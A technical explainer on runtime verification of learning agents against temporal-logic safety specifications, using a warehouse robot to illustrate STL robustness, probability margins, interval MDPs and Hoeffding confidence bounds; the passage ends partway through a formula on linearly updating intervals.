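# Runtime verification of learning agents against temporal safety specifications under a changing, uncertain world model

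## What does it mean to verify an agent while it is still learning?

Runtime verification checks a system's behaviour against a formal specification while the system runs. Software engineers developed it for programs whose failures have serious consequences and whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. An agent that learns, such as a robot that adjusts its routes based on earlier trips, is an extreme case of such a program. Any proof that the robot is safe depends on descriptions of how it acts and how its surroundings respond, and the robot keeps revising both as it learns.

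Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define the field by its object, a single run of a system. A monitor reads the finite part of the run that has happened so far (the trace) and returns a verdict on it, either online, as events arrive, or offline, from a recording. Model checking determines, before the system runs, whether every possible run of a model of the system satisfies the specification. Monitoring usually takes much less computation and needs no model, since the monitor observes the real system. However, *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) points out that runtime verification explores only a portion of the possible states, so its guarantees are weaker than those of model checking.

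Testers also check a limited number of runs, but they choose the inputs and usually stop when the product ships. A monitor checks the system on whatever inputs it meets in use, and engineers normally generate the monitor automatically from the specification instead of writing the expected answers by hand. Leucker and Schallhart describe leaving a monitor inside the finished system as "testing forever". They also separate detection from repair, so a monitor only reports violations, and another component has to diagnose the fault and act on it.

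### Stating a requirement over time

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse agent that must deliver a package without colliding with workers or other robots. In a simpler version of this task, a robot must reach a loading dock without hitting a worker. A temporal specification states such a requirement exactly. The best-known language for writing one is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for computer programs in 1977. It adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬). Signal temporal logic (STL) applies similar operators, with time bounds, to quantities that vary continuously. In the table below, d is the robot's distance from the nearest worker in metres, g is its distance from the dock in metres, and square brackets give a time window in seconds.

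| Operator | LTL formula | STL formula |
|---|---|---|
| Always (G) | G ¬collision: no collision ever happens | G[0,60] (d ≥ 0.5): for the first minute the robot stays at least half a metre from every worker |
| Eventually (F) | F dock: the robot reaches the dock at some point | F[0,120] (g ≤ 0.1): within two minutes the robot comes within ten centimetres of the dock |
| Until (U) | ¬collision U dock: the robot reaches the dock, and hits nobody before then | (d ≥ 0.5) U[0,120] (g ≤ 0.1): the robot arrives within two minutes and keeps its distance until it does |

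An STL formula yields a number as well as a true-or-false verdict: its robustness, the signed distance of one trajectory from violating the formula.

LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but a monitor has seen only the beginning of one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* handles this with three verdicts. The monitor returns "false" if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the formula, "true" if every continuation would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For the robot, "always no collision" stays inconclusive however long the robot drives safely, and turns false at the first collision. "Eventually the dock" can turn true but never false, and the "until" formula can turn either. Some reasonable requirements never get a true or false verdict. "Every package picked up is eventually delivered" stays inconclusive because a late package might still be delivered,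 and a new one might always go missing.

### Policies, world models and probabilities

No warehouse operator can demand that a robot among moving people will never, with certainty, touch one of them. The workable demand includes a probability. Delgrange's example has no figures, so let the requirement be that the robot completes ten corridor crossings without a collision with probability at least 0.95. In the notation of probabilistic model checking this is

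P≥0.95 [ ¬collision U done ]

where "done" becomes true when the robot finishes its tenth crossing. If every crossing carries the same collision probability p, independently of the others, the requirement comes to (1 − p)¹⁰ ≥ 0.95. That holds when p is at most about 0.0051, or one collision in roughly 195 crossings.

A monitor that watches one run cannot determine whether the robot meets this requirement. Ten crossings without a collision satisfy the formula inside the brackets, but a robot with a collision probability of 0.01 per crossing, about twice what the requirement permits, would still complete ten crossings without a collision 90% of the time. The 0.95 threshold applies to the probability of satisfying the formula across all possible runs, and computing that probability requires a model of those runs.

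The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and labels such as "collision" that mark the states of interest. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, illustrate it with a robot on a small grid. In one cell, the action "east" moves the robot east with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it was with probability 0.4. The MDP does not specify which action the robot takes. The robot chooses using a policy, a rule that picks an action based on what has happened so far. Once the policy is fixed, the robot's behavior depends only on chance, and a model checker can compute the probability that the robot satisfies the formula.

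An agent's world model is its learned model of how the environment responds to its actions. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards. Model-based agents construct a Markov decision process (MDP) of the environment and plan on it, while model-free agents learn by trial and error alone. A verifier needs a model to compute with, so for a model-free agent somebody else has to supply one.

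In practice, verification covers one policy, or a restricted set of them, on one model. Model checkers can also check every policy at once, so that it no longer matters which one the agent ends up with. Under Kwiatkowska and colleagues' strict definition of "verify", an MDP satisfies a probability bound only if the bound holds under all policies. For the warehouse, though, these include the policy that drives straight at the nearest worker, so hardly any useful robot would pass. The check itself need not take much computation. For a formula as simple as the robot's, computation time grows linearly with the length of the formula and polynomially with the size of the model, although for arbitrary LTL formulas it can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

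### Chance and ignorance

The probabilities in a learned model can be wrong, which adds uncertainty beyond the chance they describe. To the robot, it is a matter of chance whether a worker steps into the corridor during the next crossing. But the robot may also not know how often this happens, for example whether it is in 4 crossings out of 1,000 or in 10. This second kind of uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, is called epistemic uncertainty. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) distinguishes the two by the effect of more data, which reduces epistemic uncertainty but not the randomness in the environment (often called aleatoric uncertainty).

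A single event can involve both kinds of uncertainty. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. One can investigate the bias, but the next toss is still a matter of chance. The paper adds that the classification depends on how one models the situation. If the warehouse installs a camera at the blind corner, the robot can find out some of what was previously chance.

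When collisions are rare, it can take many crossings to learn whether the robot is safe enough. Suppose the true collision probability is 0.01 per crossing, so the robot has only a 0.904 chance of ten clean crossings and fails the requirement. It would still complete 100 crossings without a collision about 37% of the time, so a clean record of 100 is poor evidence that the robot meets the requirement. A clean record of 1,000 would be strong evidence, because a robot with that collision probability would achieve it only about once in 23,000 attempts.

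An ordinary MDP cannot record this difference. It holds one number per transition, so 0.004 estimated from fifty crossings looks the same as 0.004 estimated from fifty thousand. In *Decision-making under uncertainty*, Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) argue that MDPs capture randomness adequately but fail to account for epistemic uncertainty robustly. Researchers have since proposed several richer models. For example, in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) treat the unknown transition probabilities as random variables and judge a policy by a measure of risk on the result. Some prior knowledge is necessary in any case because, as Könighofer and colleagues observe, nobody can guarantee the safety of even the learner's first step in a completely unknown environment.

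### Why "train, then verify" fails

The simplest way to combine learning with proof is to finish the learning first. Engineers train a policy, freeze it, check it against a model and release it. Delgrange calls this "train-then-verify" and judges it "conceptually unsatisfactory and computationally brittle" where environments and goals change and agents must keep adapting. Suppose, using invented values, that the robot passed the check because it used the main corridor, where its collision probability in the model was 0.004 per crossing. The probability of ten clean crossings was then 0.996¹⁰, or about 0.961, a little above the requirement. At least three things can invalidate that result.

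**The policy changes** when the agent learns to prefer a different route. In Delgrange's version, it trains in the main corridor and then identifies a rarely visited shortcut as a high-reward choice. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because the agent has never met the forklifts that use it. If the true collision probability there is 0.01 per crossing, the chance of ten crossings without a collision falls to 0.904. The old proof is still correct, but it concerns a policy that the robot no longer follows. Könighofer and colleagues point out that nobody knows a learning system's behaviour in advance, so nobody can verify its safety upfront, even if it happens to be safe. Checking the new policy on the old model is of limited help, because a new policy tends to lead the agent to the places where the model has the least data.

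**The model changes.** The robot drives as before and the warehouse stays the same, but the robot has logged more crossings, and its estimate of the collision probability rises from 0.004 to 0.006. The computed chance of ten crossings without a collision drops to 0.942, below the requirement. The robot is no more dangerous than it was yesterday, but the current estimate no longer justifies calling it safe. New data can also lower the estimate, so that a policy that failed last week passes today.

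**The environment changes.** The warehouse takes on a second shift, and the true collision probability in the main corridor doubles to 0.008, which lowers the real chance of ten clean crossings to 0.923. This is the most awkward of the three cases because repeating the check does not reveal the problem. The verifier computes 0.961 again until new observations reach the model. Könighofer and colleagues report the same weakness in an existing safety controller that estimates the size of outside disturbances as it runs and adapts to them. When the disturbances suddenly grow, the system is temporarily unsafe.

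A real agent will often face all of these changes together, because a new policy produces new data, the data revise the model, and the revised model leads to another policy. The cases are still worth separating because they call for different remedies. A verifier can catch a change of policy or model by rerunning its computation, but it must observe the environment to catch a change there.

### Delgrange's proposal

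Repeating the computation is not new in itself. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe a long-running project with mobile robots in offices and care homes, whose control software applied model checking again and again as the map of the building changed. Delgrange wants to go further and let the result of each check steer the learning. The idea amounts to a loop:

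1. The agent updates its world model with its latest observations.
2. A verifier recomputes the satisfaction margin, that is, how far the specification is from being violated, taking into account what the model leaves uncertain.
3. If the margin falls below a safe threshold, the verifier triggers more data collection, redirects exploration towards critical regions, or rejects a risky policy update.

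The verifier would mark the new shortcut as uncertified because the model has so little data about it. The robot would either stay in the main corridor until it had learned more or gather data on the shortcut under some restraint.

The loop needs a numerical margin because a pass-or-fail verdict can come too late. As it shrinks, the margin leaves room to act before the collision. Könighofer and colleagues note that most runtime verification and enforcement methods look only at the trace, and that such enforcers step in once the trace would start to violate the specification. For a self-learning system, this may be too late to guarantee safety.

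All of this is an agenda, which Delgrange published in the Blue Sky Ideas track of AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents. It contains no experiments and does not formally define "satisfaction margin". The phrase could mean robustness, measured in the units of the signal (such as metres from the nearest worker), or a probability margin, the difference between the probability that the verifier can guarantee and the 0.95 that the specification requires. A robot could do well on one and badly on the other. The agenda also gives no rule for setting the threshold or for choosing among the responses once the margin has crossed it.

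Delgrange argues that the parts are achievable, citing earlier work on learning world models with a measurable error and on safe policy improvement, which accepts a new policy only when it is shown to be no worse than the old one. But Delgrange also acknowledges that, among the methods that already build verification into training, some need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, some require dynamics that are fully known and differentiable, and others do not scale to large domains.

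In any version of the loop, the verifier computes the margin from the world model, so the margin can only be as reliable as that model. Delgrange treats verification as continuous calibration between the learned model and the real environment, which is sensible but takes time and data. In the warehouse with the second shift, the margin doesn't change, and the loop does nothing, until data from the robot's own crossings or some other sensor changes the estimate.

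## How is the margin of a temporal specification calculated?

Delgrange's satisfaction margin could be either robustness or a probability margin. Robustness is easier to calculate because a monitor needs only the readings from one trajectory. The probability margin describes a policy, and calculating it requires a model of the environment.

### Robustness of a finished trajectory

A true-or-false verdict does not distinguish a robot that passes a worker at three metres from one that passes at 51 centimetres. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) compare two signals that both satisfy the requirement that if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. One signal does so comfortably, but the other only just manages it, and a little added noise makes it fail. They therefore define a signal's robustness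 as its distance from the nearest signal with the opposite verdict, where distance is the largest gap between the two signals at any moment. Robustness is given a minus sign if the signal violates the formula.

Searching through all possible signals for the nearest one is rarely practical, so Fainekos and Pappas estimate the distance by working through the formula from its smallest parts upwards. They work in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) also replaced truth values with real numbers, and extended the monitoring procedure to compute them. Other versions of robustness exist, but *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the one with minima and maxima as the most common in testing and monitoring. The rules for that version are as follows, where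 ρ is the robustness and x is the signal.

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| Predicate: f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x(t)) |
| Negation: ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| And: φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| Or: φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| Always: G[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t+a to t+b |
| Eventually: F[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t+a to t+b |
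| Until: φ U[a,b] ψ | the maximum, over all t′ from t+a to t+b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) over all t″ from t until just before t′ |

A predicate is a condition on the signal at one moment. The robot's condition d ≥ 0.5, for example, becomes d − 0.5 ≥ 0 and has the value d − 0.5. "And" takes the minimum because the whole formula fails if either part does. "Always" takes the minimum over time for the same reason, while "eventually" takes the maximum because the condition only has to hold once. For "until", the monitor calculates the smaller of the margin on arrival and the lowest margin on the way there for each possible arrival time, then takes the largest result.

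Suppose the robot takes four readings, one second apart, on its way to the dock. It must always stay at least half a metre from every worker and, with a looser tolerance than before, come within half a metre of the dock by the last reading:

G[0,3] (d ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,3] (g ≤ 0.5)

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest worker, d (m) | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| d − 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
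| Distance to dock, g (m) | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 − g | −5.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 | 0.2 |

The safety margin is the lowest value in its row, 0.4 m. The delivery margin is the highest value in its row, 0.2 m. The robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of the two, 0.2 m, so this trip came closer to failing on delivery than on safety.

The "until" version, (d ≥ 0.5) U[0,3] (g ≤ 0.5), also has a margin of 0.2, but the two margins can differ. If a worker had been 0.3 m away at the last reading, the "always" formula would give −0.2, while the "until" formula would still give 0.2 because it requires the 0.5 m distance only before the robot arrives. Some definitions of "until" also require that distance at the moment of arrival and would give −0.2 here, so a monitor's documentation has to specify which definition it uses.

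### How much disturbance the number allows

The robustness of 0.2 means that any other trajectory whose readings differ from these by less than 0.2 m at every moment also satisfies the formula. Fainekos and Pappas prove this for every formula of their logic, and it is useful when sensors are noisy. If the robot's distance readings are never wrong by more than 0.15 m, measurement error cannot have made a failed trip look successful. A robustness of exactly zero doesn't determine whether the trajectory satisfies the formula, because the trajectory then lies on the boundary between satisfying and violating it.

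The estimate can be smaller than the true distance. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal would have to move by 2 to violate this requirement, but the rules give 1 because they calculate a margin for each range separately and keep the larger one. For a trajectory that satisfies its formula, such errors are cautious because they understate the margin. They disappear if the formula uses only "and" and "always".

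For the robot, the gaps between readings matter more. Suppose the robot and a worker can approach each other at up to 2 m/s. Between the last two readings, the distance could fall from 0.9 m to 0.1 m and recover to 1.3 m, and the calculated safety margin would still be 0.4 m. Fainekos and Pappas address this by requiring a bound on how much the signal can change between readings. With ten readings a second, the distance could fall at most 0.1 m below the lower of two neighbouring readings, and a margin of 0.4 m would be large enough to allow for that.

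### Robustness of an unfinished trajectory

A monitor running alongside the robot has to assess the margin before the trip is over. In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) compute an interval from the lowest to the highest robustness that any continuation of the trajectory could give. The rules stay the same but operate on intervals. A past reading contributes its exact value, and a future reading contributes the range of values the predicate could take. Since the distances d and g cannot be negative, d − 0.5 is at least −0.5 and 0.5 − g is at most 0.5.

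After two readings, the lowest safety value is 0.9, so the final safety margin cannot be higher, but it could still drop to −0.5 if a worker walked into the robot. The highest delivery value so far is −3.5, so the final delivery margin cannot be lower, but it could still reach 0.5 if the robot stopped exactly at the dock. The interval for the whole formula runs from the smaller of the two lower ends, −3.5, to the smaller of the two upper ends, 0.5.

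| Readings so far | Safety (m) | Delivery (m) | Whole formula (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 to 1.6 | −5.5 to 0.5 | −5.5 to 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 to 0.9 | −3.5 to 0.5 | −3.5 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 to 0.4 | −1.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A new reading can narrow the interval but never widen it. The three verdicts of Bauer and colleagues follow from the interval's ends. The verdict is "false" once the upper end is below zero, "true" once the lower end is above zero, and "inconclusive" while zero lies between them. If the third reading had shown a worker at 0.3 m, the upper end would have dropped to −0.2, and the monitor could have reported a violation one reading before the end. Deshmukh and colleagues used such early verdicts to stop simulations whose outcome was already certain. In most of their experiments, which included industrial models of car systems, this saved 10–20%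 of the simulation time, and the monitoring added less than 1%.

The calculation can also run for as long as the robot does. For an "always" formula without a time limit, the monitor has to store only the lowest value so far, and Deshmukh and colleagues show that several other unbounded formulas need just as little memory. The result is not always informative, though. For "always eventually at the dock", a natural requirement for a robot that makes repeated deliveries, their calculation reduces to the latest reading, so the score depends only on where the robot is now and not on how many deliveries it has made.

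The interval's main weakness is its width. It allows for every continuation, including physically impossible ones, so on a long task it may be uninformative until near the end. Filling in the unseen readings with predictions would give a single number, but Deshmukh and colleagues caution that such a number "cannot be formally trusted in general" while data are missing. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, used robustness intervals to train reinforcement learning agents and found that, for formulas spanning a whole episode, values partway through give limited insight into the final result. They prefer short formulas that the monitor evaluates over a sliding window of recent readings. The robot's monitor could report the smallest distance to a worker in the last three seconds. This figure is exact at every step but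 does not cover delivery.

### Units, worst moments and deadlines

Robustness depends on the units of the signal. If the warehouse logs the dock distance in centimetres and the worker distance in metres, the two margins become 20 and 0.4, and the minimum comes from safety instead of delivery. The verdict stays the same, since rescaling never changes a sign, but a threshold chosen for the old units no longer makes sense. Unit dependence is harder to avoid when a specification also limits the robot's speed, because the minimum then compares metres with metres per second. Even with consistent units, one part of a formula can cap the robustness of the whole. The delivery margin can never exceed the tolerance of 0.5 m, so neither can the robustness of the whole formula, even if the nearest worker is a hundred metres away.

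The margin also depends on how an engineer writes the predicate. The conditions d ≥ 0.5 and d² ≥ 0.25 accept the same trips, but the squared version changes the safety margin from 0.4 to 0.56. Fainekos and Pappas avoid this by requiring the value of a predicate to be a true distance from its boundary, and their guarantee about nearby trajectories depends on this requirement. Deshmukh and colleagues use a definition that allows any real-valued function.

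Another weakness is that the minimum discards everything except the worst moment. Ahmad (2026), in *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, compares two robots that must stay at least 1 m from an obstacle. One stays 1.01 m away throughout. The other stays 5 m away apart from a single reading of 1.01 m. Both have a robustness of 0.01. Ahmad prefers a measure that Mehdipour and colleagues proposed in 2019, which averages over all moments and all parts of the formula. For "and" and "always", with margins r₁ to r_N, it equals

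[(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) … (1 + r_N)]^(1/N) − 1, if every margin is positive,

and otherwise the sum of the negative margins divided by N. "Or" and "eventually" use the mirror image. The result has the same sign as ordinary robustness and takes about as long to compute, but the margins must first be scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Dividing the robot's safety margins by 2 m gives 0.8, 0.45, 0.2 and 0.4, and an averaged score of about 0.45. A robot that stayed 0.9 m from a worker the whole way would score 0.2.

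The averaged measure helps a planner that improves a trajectory gradually, because every reading affects the average. In one of Ahmad's tests, a wheeled robot had to visit two regions in order and avoid an obstacle. The planner that used ordinary robustness failed to satisfy the specification, while those that used the averaged measure reached scores above 0.9.

That makes the average useful for planning, but it is a poor alarm. If the robot comes 0.2 m too close to a worker at one reading out of ten, the average is −0.02 before scaling. At one reading out of a hundred it is −0.002, although the worker was in the same danger. The average also doesn't show how large a disturbance would break the safety requirement. The robot's score of 0.45 corresponds to about 0.9 m on the original scale, yet a change of just over 0.4 m at the third reading would break it.

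Ordinary robustness also doesn't measure how close a trajectory comes to missing a deadline. The robot in the example reached the dock at the last permitted reading. If it had left one second late, its dock distances within the time window would have been 6.0, 6.0, 4.0 and 2.0 m, and the delivery margin would have been −1.5 instead of 0.2. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses temporal robustness, the largest amount by which a trajectory can be shifted in time without changing the verdict. The robot's temporal robustness to delays is zero, but it would be two seconds if the deadline were two seconds later. Temporal robustness doesn't measure distances, so the paper also defines a combined measure, the lowest ordinary robustness over all delays up to a chosen limit. With a limit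 of one second, the robot scores −1.5.

A learning agent needs more memory to use temporal robustness. To calculate rewards, Wang and colleagues' learner combines its most recent states into a single state, which must cover the time span of the inner formula plus the longest delay. On a map of 100 cells, a history of three steps allows up to a million combinations, and adding two steps for delays raises that to ten billion. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid the history by dropping the robustness score from training. They translate the formula into a tube, which defines the region where the robot's state should lie at each moment, and reward the agent for staying near the middle. The agent needs only its current state and the time. However, somebody has to construct the tube beforehand,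 and the agent loses reward on any trajectory that satisfies the formula but leaves the tube.

Some specifications contain no distances to measure, such as the LTL formula "no collision ever happens", which uses a yes-or-no label. In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle, Neider and colleagues grade violations of such formulas with five truth values. For "always p", these distinguish whether p always holds, fails only finitely often, holds and fails infinitely often, holds only finitely often, or never holds. A drone that wobbles during take-off and then flies steadily gets a better grade than one that never stabilises. Of the formulas that Bauer and colleagues examined, 44% can stay inconclusive forever under the three-valued verdicts, and Mascle and colleagues' monitor can give at least partial verdicts on all of them. But the robot's grade for "no collision" drops only after it has hit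 somebody, so these grades cannot replace a distance as an early warning.

### The probability margin

Robustness cannot separate skill from luck. A robot that takes a blind corner at full speed may find it empty and finish with a large margin. That margin is correct for the trip, but it is no evidence of what would have happened had a worker been there. The probability margin takes in all the trips that the policy could produce:

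probability margin = lowest probability of satisfaction under the current model − required probability

For the ten crossings, the main corridor has a margin of 0.961 − 0.95, or about 0.011, and the shortcut has a margin of about −0.046. Using the lowest probability matters when the model contains a range instead of a single estimate, as an interval MDP does. If the data show only that the collision probability per crossing lies between 0.002 and 0.006, the margin is calculated at 0.006 and is about −0.008, even though the middle of the range would pass. Probability margins also look small beside robustness values. Since no probability exceeds 1, the margin here cannot exceed 0.05.

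The two measures can rank policies in opposite order. Suppose the robot must always stay at least 0.5 m from every worker, with probability at least 0.95, and we compare two invented policies whose success rates are known exactly. Policy A keeps 3 m away on 90% of trips and comes within 0.3 m on the rest. Policy B passes at 0.6 m on every trip.

| | Robustness of a typical trip (m) | Average robustness (m) | Probability of satisfaction | Probability margin |
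|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2.5 | 2.23 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| Policy B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

An operator who watched a few trips would probably choose policy A, which fails the requirement. Averaging the margin over many trips does not help, because the wide margins on good trips outweigh the narrow failures. Researchers therefore treat the probability of satisfaction and the expected robustness as separate goals for a learner, and Gómez Ruiz and colleagues cite earlier work that poses maximising each as a different problem.

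One can also combine probability and robustness by computing the probability that robustness reaches some minimum. Wang and colleagues do this for robustness to delay, training a policy to maximise the probability that its trajectories tolerate a given delay. For the warehouse, the operator could require a robustness of at least 0.05 m with probability at least 0.95. Policy B would meet this requirement, with a little room for sensor error on every trip.

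Delgrange's loop needs the probability margin, or a combination of this kind, for decisions about policies, such as whether the robot may start using the shortcut. Robustness is better suited to following a trip in progress. New data about the forklifts can change the probability margin of an unchanged policy, but not the robustness of a trip already recorded.

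## What happens to the margin when the world model is updated?

To update the robot's probability margin, the verifier uses the log of crossings to estimate a range for each transition probability. It then finds the lowest probability of meeting the specification within those ranges and subtracts the required 0.95. The margin depends heavily on how wide the ranges are, so different methods of estimating them can give a positive or a negative margin from the same log.

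### Why a single estimate can overstate safety

For each state and action, the log records how many times the robot took that action there, N, and how many times each outcome followed, k. The obvious estimate of an outcome's probability, k/N, can be zero even when the outcome is possible. If the true collision probability on the shortcut is 0.01, the robot has a 61% chance of making 50 crossings without a collision. The estimated collision probability would then be zero, and the margin would be +0.05 instead of −0.046.

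Planning makes the problem worse because a planner selects the route with the best score, which favours routes whose estimates are too low. If the warehouse had ten such shortcuts and the robot had tried each 50 times, at least one would almost certainly have a clean record, and the planner would pick it.

In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) observed this kind of error in their experiments. Policies computed from point estimates were particularly prone to perform worse in the real environment than the learned model predicted.

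An interval MDP gives each uncertain transition probability a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value. It represents every ordinary MDP whose probabilities lie within the bounds and add up to one for each action. If the robot has never tried an action, the bounds are close to 0 and 1, and they move closer together as data come in. The lower bound of a possible transition must stay above zero so that all the MDPs in the set have the same graph of possible transitions.

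### Finding the worst case

On an ordinary MDP, a model checker can find the probability of satisfying a specification by value iteration. It gives the value 1 to states where the robot has finished its task and 0 to states where it has collided. It then repeatedly sets the value of every other state to the average value of its successors, weighted by the transition probabilities. An interval MDP has no single set of weights, so robust value iteration uses whichever weights within the intervals give the lowest average:

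Vₙ₊₁(s) = min over P of Σ P(s′) Vₙ(s′)

Here, s is the current state, s′ is a possible next state, and P is any probability distribution that the intervals for the policy's action allow. To search for the policy with the best worst case, the solver also takes the maximum over actions.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), describes an easy way to find the minimum. The solver first assigns every outcome the lower bound on its probability. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the lowest-value outcome and raising each to its upper bound until none is left. Suppose a crossing can also end with the robot turning back at an obstruction and trying again.

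| Outcome | Interval | Value | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.001 to 0.004 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Robot turns back | 0.05 to 0.15 | value of trying again | 0.146 |
| Robot gets across | 0.85 to 0.95 | 1 | 0.85 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.901, which leaves 0.099. Of this, 0.003 goes to collision, which reaches its upper bound, and the other 0.096 goes to turning back. Getting across stays at its lower bound. If the value of trying again starts at 0, successive iterations give 0.85, 0.974, 0.992 and 0.995, and the value settles at about 0.9953. Without obstructions it would be 0.996, because the robot would not have to turn back and enter the corridor again.

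For the full requirement, the solver must also count the robot's completed crossings, so it combines the map with a counter. A similar combination, called a product construction, handles other temporal formulas. Without obstructions, the worst case over ten crossings is again 0.961, with a margin of +0.011.

The solver picks the worst case separately for every state and action. Workers in one corridor cannot also be in another, so the two collision probabilities may never be at their worst together. Ignoring this dependency makes the margin more conservative than necessary, but it keeps the computation manageable. The survey by Suilen and colleagues cites a result that, for discounted rewards, evaluating a policy becomes NP-hard in general once the model includes such dependencies.

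The worst case also covers probabilities that vary over time, as long as they stay within their intervals. The survey reports that, for models of this kind and policies without memory, the worst-case value is the same whether the probabilities are fixed or can change at every step. The margin therefore remains valid while the collision probability drifts between 0.001 and 0.004, but not after the second shift raises it to 0.008.

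### Hoeffding intervals and their guarantee

The worst case is a reliable lower bound only if the intervals contain the true probabilities. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) explains that if all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − γ, then the policy's true performance is no lower than its worst-case value with at least that probability. This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee with error rate γ.

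A common way to obtain such intervals is Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent observations of an outcome with a fixed probability p,

Pr( |k/N − p| ≥ t ) ≤ 2e^(−2Nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to γ and solving for t gives the half-width of the interval:

t = √( ln(2/γ) / 2N )

This covers a single transition. A model with m uncertain transitions has m chances of a wrong interval, and the union bound limits the probability of at least one error to the sum of the individual error probabilities. Each interval may therefore use only γ/m of the error rate, so the half-width becomes

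t = √( ln(2m/γ) / 2N )

With an error rate of 0.01 and 200 observations, the half-width of each interval is 0.115 if the model has one transition and 0.175 if it has a thousand. The increase is only about 50% because the number of transitions, m, appears inside a logarithm.

The formula in the 2022 paper by Suilen and colleagues divides the half-width by the number of transitions instead of dividing the error rate. With a thousand transitions, this would give a half-width of about 0.0001, which is too narrow for Hoeffding's inequality to guarantee 99% confidence. Later work confirms that the division should apply to the error rate, inside the logarithm. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) divides the error rate among all uncertain transitions. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking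 of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) divides it first among state-action pairs and then among the possible successors of each pair.

The centre of the interval is a smaller problem. The inequality applies to the raw frequency k/N, but Suilen and colleagues centre their intervals on a smoothed estimate. Their choice of prior has the effect of adding nine imaginary observations of each outcome. For four collisions in 200 crossings, this would shift the estimate from 0.02 to about 0.06.

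Even when correctly computed, Hoeffding intervals are very wide for rare events. After four collisions in 200 crossings, the upper bound on the collision probability is 0.135, and the worst-case probability of ten clean crossings is only 0.23. A robot that never collided would need about 101,000 crossings before its margin became positive, and one that collided at a rate of exactly 0.004 per crossing would need about 2.1 million.

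Much of this comes from the formula, which sets the interval's width from N alone. It gives the same width to an outcome that happens half the time as to one that happens four times in a thousand, even though the observed frequency of the first varies far more. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution and would need only about 1,030 clean crossings at the same error rate. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, justifiably call the statistical methods in this area "quite naive".

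*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also applies Hoeffding's inequality, but to whole runs. If 96.1% of runs succeeded, the robot would need about 23,000 runs of ten crossings each to show that its success probability is at least 0.95. That is about 230,000 crossings, roughly a ninth of the 2.1 million above, and the method requires no world model. But the runs are evidence only about the policy that produced them. If the robot changes its route, it has to collect new runs, whereas it can reuse transition counts wherever the new policy takes the same actions.

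The guarantee applies only to a single check, made after a number of crossings chosen in advance. Kueffner and colleagues show that reusing the full error rate at every update invalidates many published proofs, including the one from 2022. The guarantee also assumes that the world does not change. Suppose the second shift begins after 100,000 crossings, and the robot then makes another 10,000 at the new collision probability of 0.008. The pooled estimate would still be only about 0.0044, because the old crossings outnumber the new ones by ten to one.

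### Linearly updating intervals

Suilen and colleagues' alternative, linearly updating intervals, starts from a prior interval and treats it as if it rested on a certain number of earlier observations. This number is the prior strength, n. After N new observations, k of which had the outcome in question, each bound b becomes

b′ = (n·b + k) / (n + N)

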